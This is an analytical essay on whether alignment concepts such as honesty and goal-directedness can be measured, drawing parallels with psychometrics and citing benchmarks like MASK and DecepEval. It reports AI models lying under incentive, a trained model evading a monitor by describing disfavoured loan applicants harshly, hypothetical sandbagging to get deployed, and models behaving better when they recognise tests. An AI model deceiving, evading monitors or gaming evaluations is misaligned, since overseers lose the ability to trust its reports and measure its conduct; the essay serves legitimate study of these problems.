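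The scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as well as the concept did. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all the others, sharing a concept no longer made agreement more likely. Campbell and Fiske similarly found that the method usually mattered more than the trait in measures of people.

BBQ tests models for social bias with questions such as who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that chooses John may have a bias about men or may just reason badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only measure of bias for a new model.

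Desai and colleagues found much the same patterns in models released before and after October 2024, so the results don't depend on one generation of models. But they had to assign many of the concepts themselves. They also don't treat weak correlations as proof of bad tests, since bias against women and bias against an ethnic group, for example, may be different properties.

### Three ways to be dishonest

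Researchers who measure honesty disagree about what counts as a failure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. On TruthfulQA, a model loses credit for repeating a popular misconception even if it has no information to the contrary. Desai and colleagues, following an established classification, count TruthfulQA as a test of knowledge.

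MASK compares a model's statements with its beliefs. Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. They then ask the model about the same fact in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement for a company with something to hide. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but evasive answers and omissions don't. The usual definition of lying also requires an intention to deceive, which MASK builds into the scenarios and doesn't check separately.

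Across 27 models, training computation correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty on MASK. Models trained with more computation tended to lie more, but using accuracy as a measure of honesty would have made them appear more honest. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but they show that accuracy and honesty do not always rise together.

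A third approach looks at the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures "belief misalignment", which is how far a conversation leaves the listener from the truth. Suppose a customer asks a dealer's chatbot whether a used car has been in an accident, and it has:

| What happens | Accuracy | MASK's definition | Effect on the listener |
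|---|---|---|---|
| The model's records are wrong, and it says no | False | Not a lie | Misled |
| The model has the right information and says no, but the customer doesn't believe it | False | Lie | Not misled |
| The model has the right information and says only that the car passed its last inspection | Nothing false | Not a lie | Probably misled |

The best measure depends on what people want to prevent. A regulator concerned with harm to customers might care most about the last column, while a researcher looking for models that hide what they have learned might prefer MASK.

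Other measures differ in how much incentive they give the model to deceive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measures deception on harmless prompts and gives separate scores for deceptive behaviour and deceptive intention, which correlated at about 0.7. *DecepEval* (2026) tests nine models as agents on multi-step tasks, under neutral conditions and with an inducement to deceive. Every model deceived more with the inducement, and some rankings reversed. A model could therefore score as more honest than another on harmless prompts but less honest on MASK, even if neither test is in error.

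Researchers have compared some of these measures, but only on a small scale. The dialogue study applied several of them to the same conversations and asked people to rate 60 of those conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment agreed best with the ratings. This suggests that it comes closest to what people call deceptive, though the raters could judge only what the model said, not whether that contradicted the model's beliefs. No published study seems to have tested the same large group of models with MASK, DecepEval and a measure of the effect on listeners. Until one does, nobody can say whether the disagreement over definitions much affects the rankings.

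*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) finds that most benchmarks focus on fabrication and do far less to test for omission or misleading emphasis, as in the third row of the table. It also notes that strategic deception is harder to measure because researchers have to detect a goal behind the falsehood. A test for strategic deception therefore depends on a measure of goal-directedness, another contested alignment concept.

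### Doing well and trying hard

Earlier researchers often measured goal-directedness by how well a system achieved a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that this mostly measures capability. They define it as how fully a model uses the capabilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means the model achieved the best result its capabilities allowed, even if that result was poor.

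In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. If random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres, and Model A could reach 18 but reaches 17, it scores 2/3 because it achieves two of the three centimetres it could have gained. Model B is worse at measuring and could reach only 16, but it does so and scores 1. Researchers would consider Model A more goal-directed if they went by performance, but Model B if they went by effort.

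To estimate R*, the best performance a model is capable of, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the separate parts of the task, such as judging the height of one block. Most of the eight models fell short of this estimate, often because they took too few measurements. The method assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the separate parts. A model that underperformed equally on the parts and the full task would seem to have little capability and full goal-directedness.

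Everitt and colleagues also tried two measures based on persistence: whether a model rebuilt a tower after it fell, and how many times it measured a block before answering. They report that their main measure was consistent with both of these and across tasks. This is evidence of convergence, but all the tasks took place in the same simple world of blocks, so the measures shared much of their method. The number of measurements is also flawed as a measure of persistence, as they acknowledge, because a model stuck in a loop will keep measuring without purpose.

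These tests use goals that the researchers assigned. Many safety researchers worry more about a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it, and a high score on the block tasks provides little evidence about whether a model would do so. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises attempts to measure goal-directedness at all.

### Human tests for AI models

Other researchers have given models tests designed for people, including IQ tests, personality questionnaires and professional exams. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that psychologists calibrated these tests on people, so researchers have to show measurement invariance between people and models before interpreting a model's score as they would a person's. For personality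 questionnaires, the evidence so far is against invariance, because models' answers don't vary in the patterns that human answers do.

An average score that looks human is weak evidence about a model's personality. Suppose a model answers 4 to every question on a scale from 1 to 5. If half the items are reverse-scored, those answers count as 2, and the average is 3. Human averages for the Big Five in one large sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would appear to have an ordinary personality.

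Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls such results "measurement phantoms". In one study, the factors in models' personality scores mostly reflected whether items were reverse-scored. In another, GPT-4's accuracy on a test of understanding others' false beliefs fell from 97.5 percent to zero when an object was on a box instead of in it. GPT-4 had seemed to match a six-year-old on similar tests. It is an old model, and its successors may do better.

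Lin concludes that researchers can still use human concepts. They can keep the core idea of a test, remove wording that makes sense only for people, and validate the new version on models. They would still have to establish measurement invariance before comparing models' scores with people's. Failing that check wouldn't prove that models have no personality, since a Big Five questionnaire also failed to show the expected traits among the Tsimane people.

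Another defence of these measures is to draw narrower conclusions from them. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on the same tasks can tell us something about what models can do. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves olympiad mathematics problems, which is reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook algebra problems but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. This is the same pragmatic argument made for IQ tests, and it likewise depends on scores predicting other results. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality that were designed for people failed to predict how models ranked on related tasks.

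### Separating size from capability

Larger AI models tend to do better on almost everything, a complication that factor analysis of human test scores doesn't face. Correlations between benchmarks can therefore produce a general factor that looks like g but mainly reflects model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this happens in existing studies.

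A simple calculation shows the problem. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with model size, size alone would make them correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Suppose they actually correlate at 0.82. The correlation that remains among models of the same size is:

(0.82 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.5

The benchmarks still have something in common, but much less than 0.82 suggests. If they had correlated at 0.64, nothing would remain.

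Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities" model, in which an AI system's size affects its capabilities, and those capabilities, together with measurement error, produce its scores. Applying this model to results from a large public leaderboard removed the dominant factor. The model also fit the data better for its complexity than ordinary factor analysis did, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method computer scientists had based on the relation between size and performance.

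This partly answers the objection that a factor is only a summary of correlations, because researchers can observe a model's size without using its test scores. Psychologists have no comparable number for g. But Kearns tested the method on capabilities, and researchers applying it to honesty would have to decide whether adjusting for size is appropriate. If larger models lie more because they are better at working out when a lie would help, adjusting for size would remove part of what a safety researcher wants to know.

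## Whether the psychological record carries over to alignment concepts

Many AI researchers expect to learn what honesty or goal-directedness means in a model partly by measuring it. They would build a test, try it on models, see where it goes wrong, and revise both the test and their idea of the property. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe this plan in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They argue that choosing what to measure and building the instruments depend on each other, so researchers have to refine them together. Their precedents include the thermometer and car safety. The car industry first blamed drivers for crashes and responded with driver education and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept rising, and attention moved to seat belts and the car's design, or "crashworthiness". In Europe that term later expanded to include the safety of pedestrians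 and cyclists.

Everyone agreed on how to count car deaths, so they could see whether a new safety standard reduced them. Alignment research lacks this advantage because there is no accepted count of a model's dishonest acts. People also had to decide that a safe car must protect pedestrians, since crash tests couldn't settle that question. They may likewise have to decide whether misleading omissions count as dishonest.

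AI companies describe their work in similar terms. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company is "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes the team's main method. One AI model puts another in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, and a third model judges the result. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available, and says it helped guide improvements to Anthropic's Claude models during 2025. For research that is harder to score, he suggests writing a scoring guide, optimising against it and refining it until it is hard to exploit. He expects more trouble once people can't understand what models are doing, when developers would be trying to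 raise scores on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

Drawing on psychology, Kearns presents construct validity as a way to resolve AI's evaluation crisis and uses the Big Five as an example of what it can achieve. The Big Five traits predict life outcomes, but their meaning remains unsettled because psychologists still dispute whether they are causes or summaries.

None of these researchers says that measurement alone will settle what the concepts mean. Weidinger and colleagues also want testable theories, and Leike is trying to produce a safe model, not a definition. The bolder claim appears in *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), a blog post with a dialogue between two invented researchers. According to the post, one of them could say that a provisional idea of honesty is enough to start with and that clarity will build up as the research goes on.

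### Losing sight of the goal

The invented researcher wants an honest AI so that people can ask it what its plans would lead to. He proposes training a second system to read facts from the AI's internal workings, such as where the cheese is in a maze. Researchers can check that answer because they know where the cheese is, but they can't check answers about ideas new to humanity, where they would most need honesty. His critic says he has stopped pursuing his original idea, an AI that reveals everything it is planning, and can't tell because he no longer keeps track of it. A shyness questionnaire can move away from the original idea in the same way if its designer keeps dropping the items that agree least with the rest.

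John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that iteration helps only once people understand the goal well enough to recognise progress. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he accepts that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well in most technical fields. If it also works for alignment, humanity probably survives, so he recommends concentrating on the cases where it fails.

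The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, raises a different objection in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should find out how to prevent this before building it. This objection would hold even if iteration eventually clarified every concept, because developers might not survive the early mistakes.

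### The argument from psychology

No published source seems to use the history of intelligence and personality testing to argue against relying on iteration, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. For about a century, psychologists have tested and revised measures of attributes such as intelligence, personality and depression.
2. Many of the measures became more reliable, and intelligence tests came to rank people much alike, but psychologists still disagree about what the scores denote.
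3. Repeatedly revising a measure therefore doesn't always settle what it measures.
4. Alignment concepts resemble these attributes in the ways that matter. Researchers infer them from behaviour, define them differently and have no outside standard to check them against.
5. Researchers therefore shouldn't count on repeated measurement alone to settle what alignment concepts mean.

A single clear failure is enough to disprove "always", and g provides one. But the record doesn't show how often iteration fails. Intelligence, personality and depression aren't a random sample of concepts, because they attract attention partly through their long disputes. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of success from s successes in n attempts, shows how much the choice of cases matters:

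chance of success = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Three failures give an estimate of 1/5, or 20 percent. Adding temperature and earthquake magnitude as successes raises it to 3/7, or 43 percent. The three psychological cases share many statistical methods and assumptions. If they count as only one independent failure, the estimate rises to 3/5, or 60 percent, though none of these estimates is very reliable.

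A defender of iteration could also say that psychologists never properly tried it. They often used scales without evidence of validity, and seldom said what result would show that a measure was wrong. This is a good defence for a laboratory that decides in advance what would make it change its honesty test. The defence is weaker for AI research as a whole, where only about half of benchmark papers offer any evidence of construct validity. It also doesn't fit intelligence testing very well, where some of psychology's most careful work has left the meaning of g in dispute.

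The nearest published argument, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), uses a different episode from psychology. It compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. By 1978 many researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repetitive request for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

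Summerfield and colleagues think the most important failure may have been the lack of an adequate theory. Researchers assumed they would recognize language when they saw it, and didn't consider more ordinary explanations for the signs. Summerfield and colleagues find the same weakness in research on scheming. In one study, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions.

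The ape research supports only part of the argument from psychology. Researchers misled themselves by not saying what would count as language, but Terrace exposed the mistake with better measurement, without first settling what language is. He could do so because the rival explanations predicted different behavior. An ape composing sentences shouldn't have depended so heavily on its trainers' cues.

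### Advantages of testing models

The comparison in step 4 can be challenged because models are easier to study than people in several ways. People gain about four points on average when they retake an intelligence test, but a model retains nothing from an earlier test unless its developers train it on the results or give it a record of them. Researchers can therefore repeat a question with one detail changed. They can also keep old models and give them tests written years later. Psychologists studying the Flynn effect would learn a lot if they could give today's tests to the young adults of 1950.

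Testing models is also comparatively cheap, as Freiesleben points out, though the costs can still be large. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 for commercial models and took 20,000 hours of chip time for open ones. But the Scottish researchers who linked childhood intelligence to survival waited 68 years for their results.

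Freiesleben recommends specifying how a capability should relate to other capabilities before designing a test for it, which would give researchers predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For reasoning, he would start with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities, while allowing that capabilities may be related differently in models.

Researchers can also alter a model internally. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of how readily models deceive in a multiplayer game, used honesty steering, which pushes a model towards honesty by changing its internal activity as it runs. It also used an add-on that other researchers had trained to make a model more honest. Trendler doubted that psychologists could control the attributes they study, and these methods give AI researchers much more control. They still have to check that steering changes honesty without also making the model blunter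 or more cautious.

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a related check, which is to change a model's personality and see whether its safety score moves while its capability stays the same. Suppose researchers tell a model to be more agreeable, and its score rises from 70 to 80 on a safety benchmark but stays at 85 on a knowledge test. The safety benchmark must then measure something besides knowledge, which is useful to know because, as *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) notes, scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. But the benchmark could be measuring agreeableness rather than safety.

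### Training a model to deceive

Perhaps the greatest advantage is that researchers can train a model to have a known property and then see whether a test detects it. No psychologist can produce a person with a chosen level of extraversion. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examine whether this works for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They conclude that researchers lack the examples they would need, because they can't confidently label a model's behaviour as strategic deception. They adapt a classification from research on animals:

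| Level of deception | Animal or human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator makes pictures that another network can't tell from real ones |
| Conditioned | A dog has learned that whining at the door gets it let out to play | A model has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice |
| Tactical | A poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold | A model does badly on a test because it reasons that this will help it get deployed |

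Researchers can distinguish conditioned from tactical deception by varying what the target believes. If the dog's owner is clearly sceptical and the dog keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit. Researchers can do the same with a model by changing its prompt, but some cases remain unclear. In one experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the final decision. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. The researchers knew exactly how they had trained the model, but they couldn't tell from that which of these they had produced.

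Smith and colleagues raise two further problems that affect MASK, which compares a model's statements with its beliefs. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part without trying to mislead anyone. Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its original belief may be sincere. Smith and colleagues consider several remedies, such as reading the model's written reasoning and looking for falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. They think these would help but don't seem to be enough on their own. In the worst case, they think, no fact about current language models determines whether they are deceiving strategically.

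Researchers can use trained models to rule out many explanations, but they still need an account of what it means for a model to believe or want something. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) only hypothesizes that AI systems have stable underlying attributes. Summerfield and colleagues give a reason to doubt this by comparing a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is weak evidence of the actor's own beliefs. An honesty test might likewise measure the role that a prompt brings out, and a different prompt might bring out another role.

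### Tests that stop working

In other ways models are harder to measure than people. For example, developers can train a model against the failure that a test detects. Leike reports that Anthropic created training material to stop its models from taking harmful actions when they work as agents. The measured rate of these actions fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and was still there when he wrote. The models may have become less willing to do harm, or they may have learned how to behave in that kind of scenario, like children drilled on the items of an intelligence test. Leike also mentions better results on other tests and favourable impressions from users, which make a broad improvement more likely. Developers could check by leaving entire types of scenario out of the training and testing whether failures fall in those too.

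Models may also recognise a test and behave better because of it. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to do this. Afterwards the model recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less, so Leike's best guess is that recognition played a fairly minor part in the progress he describes. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is also optimistic, because models haven't shown very significant scheming, but warns that if they did scheme, their awareness of their situation would make alignment hard even to measure. Summerfield and colleagues question some of the evidence for this awareness. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations, but that doesn't establish that a model knows when it is being tested.

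Researchers may not have time to validate even a sound test before new models replace the ones they studied. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 four months later and Opus 4.5 two months after that. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) accordingly treats a model's profile as a snapshot of one version. Suppose researchers spend six months establishing that models with a score of 90 on an honesty test tell one lie in a thousand conversations. By then the developer may have released two new models, for which a score of 90 corresponds to a different rate of lying. The Flynn effect also changed what a given IQ score meant, but over decades.

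Frequent releases can also help. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports the argument that gradual progress lets researchers iterate across successive models rather than needing to get alignment right on the first try. Each new model may be similar enough to the last that most of what researchers know about a test still applies. But small errors can build up. If each version lies 20 percent more often than the last at the same test score, the fifth successor will lie about two and a half times as often as the original (1.2⁵ = 2.49). Researchers would notice this only if they compared the score with real conversations again every few versions.

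### Whether anyone needs a precise definition

Some alignment researchers would reply that none of this requires a precise definition. Nobody has a formal definition of a table or democracy, yet people use both words successfully. On this view, goal-directedness is a loose cluster of traits, and researchers should work out which traits are useful to include. Anthropic takes a similar approach to ethics. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the company trains Claude to be "broadly good" and to reason about what that means in different circumstances. Anthropic's Amanda Askell says people across cultures share some ethics, such as a dislike of being manipulated.

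Relying on agreement about clear cases works well for tables because hardly anyone gains by passing something else off as a table. But a government that wants to be called democratic can hold elections and jail its opponents, and people who agree about the clear cases may then disagree about whether it is a democracy. Training can create a similar problem for honesty. If developers penalise a car dealer's chatbot only for false statements, it may learn to mislead customers with true ones. Agreement that plain lies are dishonest doesn't settle whether those answers are too.

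The developers could avoid arguing over the word by measuring false statements and misled customers separately. That would be an improvement, but they would still have to decide which matters more when one model makes fewer false statements and another misleads fewer customers.

Terrace didn't need a precise definition of language to show that the trainers' cues explained many of Nim's signs, which supports the view that research can advance without one. But he needed to know what would count against the claim that Nim was using language, and researchers who only expected to know language when they saw it had no such test. Researchers who study honesty in models could similarly leave the definition open and still say in advance what would show that a model isn't honest.

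### Theories without agreement

Psychology has had theories, some of them mathematically exact, but they haven't settled what g is. So if measurement isn't enough to clarify alignment concepts, working out a theory first may not be enough either.

Attempts to formalise alignment concepts have also met difficulties. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* finds technical and conceptual problems in formalising goals and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The post *A hermeneutic net for agency* argues that alignment needs better concepts. It says that a utility function, a formula for how highly an agent values each state of the world, captures only some of what people want from corrigibility.

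The argument from psychology is therefore no reason to prefer theory to measurement. People who studied heat needed both. Wentworth is right that researchers must be able to recognise progress, but Terrace's example suggests that they can sometimes learn from the measurements themselves how to recognise it.

AI developers also have much less time than the investigators of heat had. Leike hopes AI models will speed up the research, and reports that Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code by January 2026. However, he says the team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", whose answers are hard to score. Deciding what honesty means looks like one of these tasks. A reader of his post added that closely related models would tend to make the same mistakes, so they couldn't correct one another as independent research groups do.
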